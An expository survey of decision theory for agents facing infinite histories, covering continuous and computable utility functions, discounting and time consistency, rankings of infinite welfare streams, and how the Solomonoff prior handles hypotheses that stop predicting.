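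In 1977 the economist David Kreps studied similar problems, with countably many stages, finitely many actions and an arbitrary utility function on the whole sequence of states. Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem by working back from later decisions to earlier ones, and Kreps extended its standard tools beyond the usual sums of rewards. He used two conditions, upper and lower convergence of utility. Upper convergence plays much the same role as upper semicontinuity does here.

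A best policy can exist even if the utility function is neither continuous nor upper semicontinuous. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers a button that yields 10 whenever the agent presses it and −10 if it never does. The utility stays at 10 however late the agent presses, but drops to −10 in the limit, where the agent never presses. Pressing at step 1 is still a best policy, and so is pressing at step 50. Without these conditions, however, a best policy is not guaranteed. One may exist in one environment and not in another, and an agent with a universal prior has to plan for all of them together.

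### Computable utility functions are continuous

One reason to accept continuity is that every computable utility function is continuous. A utility function is computable if there is a program that takes any margin of error ε > 0 and any infinite history, reads a finite part of the history, prints a number within ε of the history's utility, and halts.

Suppose the program halts on history h after reading the first n steps. On any other history with the same first n steps, it reads the same symbols and prints the same number. That number is within ε of the utility of each history, so the two utilities are within 2ε of each other. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, u is continuous at h.

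Kosoy had stated this result without proof, and a reader who posts as Frank_R offered a counterexample. In it, histories are sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. If a sequence contains no 2, its utility is the sum of sₖ · 2^−(k+1), where sₖ is the kth symbol, which gives a number between 0 and ½. If a 2 occurs anywhere, the utility is ¾. This function is not continuous, since the sequence of all zeros has utility 0, and replacing one zero with a 2, however far along, raises the utility to ¾.

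Kosoy replied that the function is not computable either. On the sequence of all zeros, the supposed program must halt after reading some number m of symbols. On a sequence with m zeros followed by a 2, it never reaches the 2, so it prints the same number as before. But the correct values for the two sequences are 0 and ¾, and no number is within ¼ of both. (Kosoy's reply asked for an accuracy of ½, which is slightly too lax, because 0.4 would pass for both sequences. Any accuracy finer than ⅜ works.) Frank_R agreed and wrote out a proof of the general result.

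The converse is false, since multiplying a discounted sum of rewards by an uncomputable number gives a function that is continuous but not computable.

Frank_R also pointed out that if only finitely many events can affect utility by more than ε, continuity may not suit an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present. In Frank_R's view, such agents are hard to study anyway because their sums of rewards may not converge, and learning theorists usually avoid them by assuming a discount or a finite horizon.

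### The dispute over discontinuous preferences

Demski regards the requirement of computability as a mistake. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, on which a rational agent's utility is a computable function of a complete description of the world. (He also objects to the complete descriptions, but that argument is about what goals can refer to.) His main example is the button worth 10 or −10. A program that looks for the press will find it if there is one, but will search forever on a history without a press. So the view rules out a preference that anyone can state in a sentence. A defender could welcome this as a way of avoiding paradoxes. Demski wants the theory to cover every coherent preference, meaning one that nobody can use to exploit the agent, so that it doesn't rule out things people actually want.

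Excluding discontinuous utility functions rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, someone might want humanity to eradicate a disease at some point and not mind when. A continuous utility function cannot represent this preference because, as t grows, the value of eradicating the disease at step t must approach the value of never eradicating it.

Changing the description of histories does not avoid the problem. A commenter on Demski's essay suggested a model with two outcomes, "pressed" and "not pressed", which makes utility trivial to compute. Demski replied that an agent can only observe whether it has pressed the button so far. He also considered adding an initial symbol to each history to record whether a press will ever occur, so that utility depends only on that symbol. But one of the new sequences begins with "pressed" and contains no press, so it describes no possible history.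 Removing it leaves a set that is not compact, because histories with later and later presses converge to the removed sequence.

Demski's alternative is the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which Richard Jeffrey developed with mathematical results by Ethan Bolker. It has no utility function over complete histories. Instead the agent assigns a probability P and a value U directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow". Events can be as coarse as the agent's own thoughts, and there need not be any event so detailed that it settles everything. The values have to fit together. If an event E can happen either with A or without A, then its value is the weighted average of the two cases:

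U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

In ordinary expected utility theory, one starts with the utilities of complete histories and derives this equation. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the equation is a constraint on values that the agent already has.

Demski illustrates this with an agent that assigns probability 2^−(t+1) to pressing at step t, for t = 1, 2, 3, …, and probability ½ to never pressing. Its expected utility at the start is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. After n steps without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). This probability is ⅓ after one step, which gives an expected utility of about −3.3, and 1/9 after three steps, which gives about −7.8. After ten steps, the expected utility is about −9.98. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate these values, although no program can compute the underlying utility function.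 The agent would press at once because pressing immediately has utility 10 at every step.

Kosoy is not persuaded, and finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. Such functions remove the guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Kosoy is also wary of generalising for its own sake and would prefer to understand the simplest interesting case first. For rational agents, that is the computable case, which nobody understands thoroughly yet.

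Kosoy also objects that moving to events does not always make the calculations possible. Suppose that coin tosses select a random computer program at the start, and that a mechanism presses the button at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The probability of a press at any given step is computable, because a program can read at most n coin tosses in n steps, so one can run every possibility for n steps and count those that halt at step n. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, or Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility, 20Ω − 10, is therefore also uncomputable. Waiting does not help, because after n steps without a press, the probability of a later press is (Ω − q)/(1 − q), where q is the computable probability of a press by step n, and anyone who could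 compute this could compute Ω. An agent choosing between this mechanism and a sure utility of c would need to know whether 20Ω − 10 is greater than c, and no program can answer that for every c.

This is a strong reply to the claim that agents need only the values of events and don't have to compute the utility function. Demski's example works because the agent's beliefs about the button follow a simple formula. But under a Solomonoff prior, cases like Kosoy's are part of the agent's ordinary beliefs.

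Demski ultimately prefers to build on logical induction rather than the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them. An agent built this way could keep revising its estimate of Ω without ever knowing how accurate it was. Demski would aim for a bound on the agent's losses rather than an optimal policy, though he grants that this is harder for utility than for beliefs. He also concedes that where delay brings a real benefit, the agent might procrastinate forever while remaining confident that it will stop. That belief would be coherent, since no finite amount of waiting refutes it. A person watching might well object, and Demski treats the failure as an alignment problem, to be solved by letting the agent learn from such objections.

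Other participants in the discussion argued about whether preferences have to be computable. One imagined a machine that runs a program and awards a unit of utility if the program ever halts, and said that requiring computability should not rule out wanting the award, even though it makes optimisation easier. Another answered that such a machine could pay out a bitcoin but not a unit of utility, since a payment that arrives after its owner's death does the owner no good. This reply works for money but is weaker for goals that do not depend on the agent being there, such as eradicating a disease.

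### Choosing when no option is best

Philosophers have asked what a rational agent should do if it does face such a choice. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any pieces she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1 whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and still stays, and if she takes infinitely many, she is leaving anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

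If the pieces are ½, ¼, ⅛, … of the apple and expulsion lowers utility by 10, then taking the first n pieces has utility 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and taking all of them has utility 1 − 10 = −9. As with the button, the options keep getting better, but their limit is very bad.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's inference if Eve has to settle on a complete selection at the start. If there were finitely many selections, some selection would be best, and it would include every piece that is better to take whatever else she does. With infinitely many, there may be no best selection, so the inference fails. They conclude that "What should I do?" then has no single answer. If utility is bounded, one can at least offer the vague advice to pick a large number. If someone can choose any finite lifespan and values each extra year equally, even that advice has no content, and one can only say that more years are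 better than fewer.

The advice to pick a large number amounts to choosing a near-optimal policy, one whose expected utility is within ε of the least upper bound V. Such a policy exists for any bounded utility function, continuous or not, because otherwise V − ε would be a smaller upper bound. In the undiscounted button problem, pressing at step 100 comes within 0.01 of V. The choice of ε is arbitrary, and an agent that accepts a gap of 0.01 could have reduced it to 0.001 by waiting until step 1,000.

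Continuity makes near-optimal policies easier to describe, even though it also guarantees an optimal one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that plans perfectly for 44 steps and then acts at random loses less than 0.01. (With two actions and two observations, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ histories of that length, so "easier to describe" does not mean easy to compute.)

Eve's position changes if she decides about the pieces one after another. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she is again choosing a complete selection. If she cannot, and she is certain that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take each piece as it comes, and so to lose the Garden. Resolving to stop at a million does not help, because she will have a good reason to break the resolution at the next piece. They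 compare her to an endless series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others and serves Eve best by taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist, who judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, might have adviser 37 refuse, as a sign that similar advisers will refuse too. Arntzenius and his co-authors are causal decision theorists and do not accept this.

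The binding also has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one. With infinitely many pieces on offer, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed this out.

Another of their cases shows that deciding step by step can fail even where a best policy exists. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best policy. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent on each occasion and may say "0" forever. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Fred is irrational only if he could have formed an effective intention at the start and did not. In their view, Eve and Fred can lose without any failure of reasoning, because they lack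 the power to bind themselves.

Meacham (2010) disagrees in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He suggests that we should not excuse a decision rule on the grounds that it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that accepting this excuse would have surprising consequences for several other debates in decision theory.

An agent that chooses a whole policy before its first action and then follows it can, by definition, bind itself. It can decide to press the button at step 100 and collect 0.99. An agent that reconsiders at every step and switches whenever it finds a better plan will reach step 100, see that step 101 is worth slightly more, and keep waiting.

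## Discounting, reward sums and consistency over time

Researchers in reinforcement learning seldom meet these problems, because they nearly always use one kind of utility function, the discounted sum of rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives. Whether this is true depends on what may count as a reward.

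### Writing a utility function as a sum

For any finite history, let U be the lowest utility that an infinite continuation of it can have. At each step, give the agent a reward equal to the change in U. The first n rewards sum to the current value of U minus its starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. If the utility function u is continuous, U converges to the utility of the infinite history as the finite history grows, so the infinite sum of rewards plus the starting value of U equals u.

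Suppose utility is 1 if the tenth observation repeats the first and 0 otherwise. The reward is then 0 at every step except the tenth, where it is 1 if the two observations match. Working out that reward requires remembering the first observation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a similar construction for finite histories in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They point out that it makes the reward hypothesis trivially true but in general requires a complete memory of the past.

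Some discontinuous functions are also sums of this kind. For the goal of never observing hell, the reward is 1 at the start and −1 the first time hell appears. But no rewards add up to a utility function that is 1 if heaven appears infinitely often and 0 otherwise. For any choice of rewards, there is a history that shows hell until the running total falls below ¼, which must happen eventually because hell forever after would give utility 0. The history then shows heaven until the total exceeds ¾, then hell again, and so on. Heaven appears infinitely often in this history, but the total never converges.

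Assuming the usual discounted sum of rewards restricts the utility function much more than assuming continuity does, because each reward depends only on the latest step or the current state, and all rewards share one discount rule.

### Axioms for discounted rewards

Bowling and colleagues identify the preferences that rewards of this restricted kind can represent. They consider preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. Their first four axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the standard foundation for expected utility.

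1. Completeness: of any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (This concerns probabilities, and differs from the continuity of u.)
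5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two distributions multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The fifth axiom is new, and it has an exact form that mentions only preferences. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the distribution A with t in front of every history. For each t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B. The other gives t·B with that probability and otherwise A. In terms of the utility function that the first four axioms supply, this means

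u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A), and applying it repeatedly produces a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, every such sum satisfies the axioms. The familiar form with a single discount factor requires γ(t) to be the same for every step.

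A general utility function can violate the fifth axiom. Take a two-step version of the earlier example, where utility is 1 if the second observation repeats the first. In the second step, heaven is better than hell by 1 if the first observation was heaven, and worse by 1 if it was hell. Let d be the utility of heaven alone minus that of hell alone. The axiom requires γ(heaven) · d = 1 and γ(hell) · d = −1, so d would have to be both positive and negative. Including the first observation in the state fixes this, because rewards can then depend on it. If the state includes the whole history, the restriction disappears.

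Some goals violate independence, one of the earlier axioms. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants to maximise the mean of the total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the coin's result guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. Rewards that depend on the coin's result can make this behaviour optimal. But the agent also prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, yet prefers a sure 1 to a coin toss between 1 and 2. This violates independence, so no utility function over histories represents the preference.

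*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts from preferences over pairs of a state and a policy, and adds three axioms to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Policies that produce the same behaviour must be equally good. The agent must rank future policies the same way before and after taking an action. Following a policy for long enough must be worth almost as much as following it forever. The axioms imply that utility is a sum of rewards, but with a discount factor that depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run.

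Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can jump down from the high path to the middle one and from the middle to the low one, but cannot climb back. Staying on the high path forever has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. If the agent starts on the middle path, jumping immediately has a utility of 80, and jumping after one more step has a utility of 70. If it starts on the high path, jumping down twice in a row has a utility of 70 if it begins immediately and 60 if it first takes one more step.

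With a single discount factor γ, one step along the middle path must have reward 70 − 80γ, so staying there forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). Staying on the high path forever is likewise worth (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). The middle path is therefore worth 10 more than the high path for every γ, when it should be worth 50 less. Separate discount factors of 0.5 for steps along the high path and 0.875 for steps along the middle path reproduce all the utilities.

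### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

With a constant γ, the steps after step N carry a fraction γᴺ of the total weight, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε has to look ahead ln ε / ln γ steps, rounded up. This number is its effective horizon.

| Discount factor | Steps that carry half the weight | Steps needed for an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
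| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

The horizon is measured from the current step, so at step 1,000 an agent with γ = 0.9 still looks about 44 steps ahead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

### Why the best plan stays best

An agent with a fixed utility function that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon an optimal plan. Suppose a policy π has the highest expected utility at the start, and this utility is finite. Let h be a history that π reaches with positive probability, and suppose some other policy would do better from h onwards. Then the agent could have planned from the start to follow π but switch to the other policy at h. This combined policy reaches h with the same probability as π and differs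 from π only after h. Its expected utility is therefore higher than that of π by the probability of h times the improvement after h, which contradicts the assumption that π was optimal.

Environments L and R from the earlier example have prior weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a signal that is right nine times in ten arrives before the agent chooses. At the start, planning to go left after a signal for L contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to expected utility, and planning to go right contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Once the signal arrives, Bayes' rule divides both numbers by 0.42, the probability of that signal, giving 0.86 and 0.14, so left is still better.

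Wyeth and Hutter note that in their version of AIXI, too, an optimal policy stays optimal at all times except with probability 0. The exception matters because a policy can be optimal at the start and still prescribe something foolish after a history it never reaches. To avoid this, one can require the policy to maximise expected utility after every history the environment could produce, including those that follow actions the policy would not take. The argument also assumes that an optimal policy exists, and the agent that kept postponing the undiscounted button press had none.

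Consistency depends on the independence axiom as well. Suppose an agent wants as much reward as possible, but only if its expected safety score is not negative. Option X gives a reward of 1 and a score of −1, and option Y gives a reward of 0 and a score of 1. A coin toss will either impose Y or let the agent choose. Beforehand, the agent plans to choose X, since the expected score is then ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. If the coin lets it choose, however, X on its own has a score of −1, so the agent must abandon its plan. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind violate independence. (Agents that use credal sets also need a special update rule to keep their plans.)

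### Discount rules that start afresh

An agent can also reverse its plans because its utility function changes over time. Suppose it weights each future reward by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay always measured from the current step. It can choose either 10 units of reward at step 10 or 15 units at step 12.

| Step at which the agent compares them | Value of 10 units at step 10 | Value of 15 units at step 12 |
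|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The agent at first plans to wait for the larger reward, but it is indifferent at step 7 and prefers the smaller reward from step 8 on. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the two-step wait always multiplies the value of the larger reward by 0.81. The larger reward is then worth 12.15 units at step 10, so the agent prefers to wait at every step.

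People show similar reversals. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes three ways to act under such a rule. A naive agent solves its problem afresh at every moment, so in the example it plans to wait but then takes the 10 units. A pre-committed agent binds itself at step 1 and gets 15. A sophisticated agent predicts its change of mind and looks for a plan that it will never want to abandon. If it cannot bind itself, that plan is to take the 10 units.

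Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that counts only rewards at the current and next steps, and weights them equally. It can collect only one reward, worth ½ now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ at the one after, and so on. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never gets anything. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth use the same kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think serious failures are rare in such programs because most strategic games do not have rewards like these.

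Their main theorem says exactly which discount rules are consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

If this holds, the agent at step k has only rescaled its original weights, which does not change the ranking of policies. If it fails, the relative weights of at least two future steps have changed between step 1 and step k. We can then choose a reward for each of those two steps so that the agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k.

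If the weights depend only on the delay, the only consistent rule is geometric discounting, in which each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in the 1950s. Weights tied to the calendar can follow any pattern and still be consistent. For example, an agent can give step t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)) and never recompute it. It then values the 10 units at 0.091 and the 15 units at 0.096 whenever it compares them. Under this rule, half of the remaining weight at step k lies in the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Hutter finds this appealing because it avoids fixing a time scale in advance, and remarks that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years.

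Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as judged at the start, by the accumulated changes in the weights from one step to the next, so a rounding error in γ cannot cause a large loss.

Combining goals with different discount factors can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) considers an agent that can work or play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. So the agent plays at the first step and plans to work from the second. At the second step it restarts both sums, gets the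 same answer and plays again. This repeats at every step, so the agent plays forever, which has the lowest total of the four plans.

The combined sum is a valid utility function over infinite histories. If the agent keeps the weights it had at the start, then at the second step play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so it chooses work from then on. But its rewards must then depend on how much time has passed. Pitis proves that, under the usual axioms, any consistent way of combining goals with different discount factors requires rewards that depend on the past. One extra number per goal is enough to record the relevant information about the past.

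### Refusing to discount

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that it is "ethically indefensible" to count one generation's welfare for less than another's because it comes later. One answer is that γ can represent the probability of surviving each step, instead of a preference for earlier rewards. Lattimore and Hutter mention this justification, along with a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to model such risks as part of the environment and drop the discount. The reward sums then converge only if the environments are restricted to those where expected rewards fade over time.

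Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1 at every second step both have an infinite total. The overtaking criterion compares running totals, and ranks one policy above another if its total eventually becomes and stays higher. Some pairs remain unranked. For example, if one policy's rewards repeat 1, 0, 0, 1 and another's repeat 0, 1, 1, 0, the lead keeps changing hands. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion's ranking.

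Another option is the long-run average, the limit of (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows. This avoids infinite totals but ignores any finite part of the history, so a million steps of hell followed by heaven forever is as good as heaven forever. If pressing a button starts an endless heaven, an agent that maximises the average loses nothing by waiting another step, however long it has already waited. One can break such ties by comparing the sums of the differences between each reward and the average, which would count the million steps of hell as a loss of a million. Bowling and colleagues show that comparing running totals of reward breaks ties in the same way when these sums converge.

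The average may also fail to exist. Hutter's example has one step of reward 1, two of reward 0, four of reward 1, eight of reward 0, and so on, so the running average swings between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever. If the average does exist, the normalised discounted sum approaches it as γ tends to 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) applies this connection by using a discount factor close to 1 to tackle average-reward problems. The same limit is used later to test whether an agent learns. Hutter also considers what happens when the agent's age grows and the discount weights stay fixed, instead of changing γ. If the average and the discounted value of future rewards both converge, they have the same limit in any environment.

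### Ranking infinite streams impartially

Economists have studied to what extent a ranking of infinite streams of numbers can treat all times alike, where each number is the welfare of one generation. They consider two conditions on the ranking. Under anonymity, swapping the numbers of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better than another if it is higher for at least one generation and lower for none.

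No continuous utility function satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. By anonymity, the streams 1, 0, 0, 0, …; 0, 1, 0, 0, …; 0, 0, 1, 0, …; and so on all have the same utility, c. They converge to the stream of all zeros, so continuity would give that stream utility c, but strong Pareto requires its utility to be lower. Upper semicontinuity, the weaker condition that guarantees a best policy, also fails, because it would require the all-zeros stream to have utility at least c.

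This argument counts two streams as close if they agree for a long time from the start. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) also considers a stricter measure of distance, the largest difference in any single period. By that measure, the three streams above do not get closer to the zero stream. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) reports Diamond's result that the two conditions still rule out continuity if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1.

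In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without continuity, no real-valued function satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1. To see why, number the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in place n if qₙ is less than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher value than x(r), so there is a gap between their values.

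For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has all the ones of x(r) and infinitely many more. If the extra 1 in y(r) is in a place where x(s) has a 0, anonymity lets us move it to a place where x(s) has a 1 and x(r) has a 0. Strong Pareto then makes x(s) better than y(r), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. There would therefore have to be a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1, each containing a different rational number. This is impossible, because the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not.

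Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying both conditions exists, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later proved that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so an agent could not use it to make decisions.

Weaker versions of the Pareto condition allow explicit functions. If welfare has finitely many possible values, the lower limit of the running average satisfies anonymity. It also rewards any improvement that affects a fixed fraction of generations in the long run and harms none. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, use a condition that applies only when one stream is higher than another for all but finitely many generations and lower for none. The higher stream must then be ranked better. They prove that a function satisfying this condition and anonymity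 exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. Their function is also stationary, meaning that removing a shared first number from two streams does not change which is better.

When the welfare levels are 1, 2, 3, …, their function first counts the generations at the lowest level, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal, it compares the next level up, and so on, until it reaches a level that occurs infinitely often in both streams. It ignores all levels above that one. Applied to heaven and hell, the function ranks three steps of hell above four, even if they are a million years away. But it gives the same value to all histories with infinitely many steps of hell, so one step of hell in every million is as bad as hell forever.

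## Choosing the prior, and hypotheses that stop predicting

A utility function and a discount rule determine what the agent wants, but its actions also depend on its prior. An agent with finitely many hypotheses could weight them equally, but equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1, so some environments have to start out more probable than others. The Solomonoff prior favours environments with short descriptions.

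### Programs as hypotheses

The prior is defined relative to a universal machine, which can run every program and is in effect a programming language. Each hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and produces probabilities for the observations. An environment ν has weight 2^−K(ν), where its Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on this machine. No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, so no infinite bit string starts with two different programs. A fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all infinite bit strings start with any given n-bit program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

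Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also define the prior in a second way, as the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin tosses will print a given sequence of observations in response to the agent's actions. The two definitions are equivalent, although they need not give exactly the same values.

The best argument for this prior is that its predictions become accurate. If the true environment μ is computable and never stops producing observations, the expected squared difference between the mixture's prediction and the true probability, summed over all future steps, is at most K(μ) · ln 2. Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ, so an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a total of at most about 693. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. *Death and Suicide in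 Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses this bound, which covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes.

### Why some hypotheses stop

No algorithm can tell which programs predict forever, though it would be convenient to admit only those. For any program q, one can write an environment that runs q one step at a time, shows heaven after each step, and stops predicting if q halts. This environment predicts forever exactly when q never halts, so a test for environments that predict forever would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the prior has to include hypotheses that stop predicting along with those that don't. One can still define a mixture that leaves out the programs that stop, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for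 some universal machines no program can even approach the mixture's values in the limit.

If a hypothesis may stop, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. A semimeasure is a rule ν that allows this. For every history h and action a, it requires only that

ν(h) ≥ the sum of ν(hao) over all observations o,

where a probability measure would require equality. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. If a hypothesis gives heaven a probability of 0.6 and hell 0.3 at the first step, the loss there is 0.1. If it does the same after a history of probability ½, the loss is 0.05. Solomonoff's mixture has some loss after every history, because for every history there are programs that print it and then halt or run in circles.

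Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem turns a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution on a larger space. For a fixed policy, there is exactly one distribution P over finite and infinite histories under which the probability of beginning with h matches the joint probability of h under the policy and environment, for every finite h. The probability that the history ends at h is the loss at h, calculated from the same joint probabilities. The proof also uses Carathéodory's theorem.

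In their example, histories consist of 0s and 1s, and every string of length n ≥ 1 has probability 2^−(n+1). The two strings of length one have probability ¼ each, so half of the probability is lost before the first symbol, and none is lost later. P assigns the lost half to the empty history and spreads the other half evenly over the infinite histories, as a fair coin would. A utility function defined only on infinite histories has no value for the empty history, so it covers only half of the probability.

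### Three values for one policy

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment that has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability ½, and otherwise the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and no probability is lost. The value of always choosing action 2 depends on how the agent treats the lost probability.

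It can take the loss literally, as the chance that its history ends. This is the death reading, and it requires a utility for every finite history. The obvious choice here is the sum of the weighted rewards received so far. The reward at step t arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 2 is worth

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔,

and the agent prefers action 1. Nothing forces this choice of utilities. Designers can value finite histories as they like, and a best policy still exists if the function is continuous over finite and infinite histories together.

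Alternatively, the loss can represent ignorance. The program has stopped predicting, but the world goes on, and the hypothesis contains no information about what comes next. It then corresponds to a credal set, a whole set of probability distributions over infinite histories. Roughly, these are the distributions that one can make by taking the probability lost at each finite history and spreading it in any way over that history's continuations. To get a single number out of this, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

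∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability of the infinite histories with utility at least b, plus the probability lost at finite histories whose continuations all have utility at least b. (If utilities can be negative, the formula has a second integral, of ν(u ≥ b) − 1 over negative b.) If no probability is lost, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes action 2 worth more than ⅔ in the perilous environment, without giving the figure, but it is easy to calculate. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2. After n rewards of 2, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, which makes the total 2 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 2⁻ⁿ = 2 − 2⁻ⁿ. The agent is therefore certain of a utility of at least 1. It has at least 1.5 if it gets one reward of 2, which has probability ½, and at least 1.75 if it gets two, which has probability ¼. The slices add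 up to

1 × 1 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + … = 4/3.

Averaging the worst cases directly gives the same answer. The interaction ends after exactly n rewards with probability 2^−(n+1), so the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1.5 + ⅛ × 1.75 + … = 4/3. So the agent now prefers action 2.

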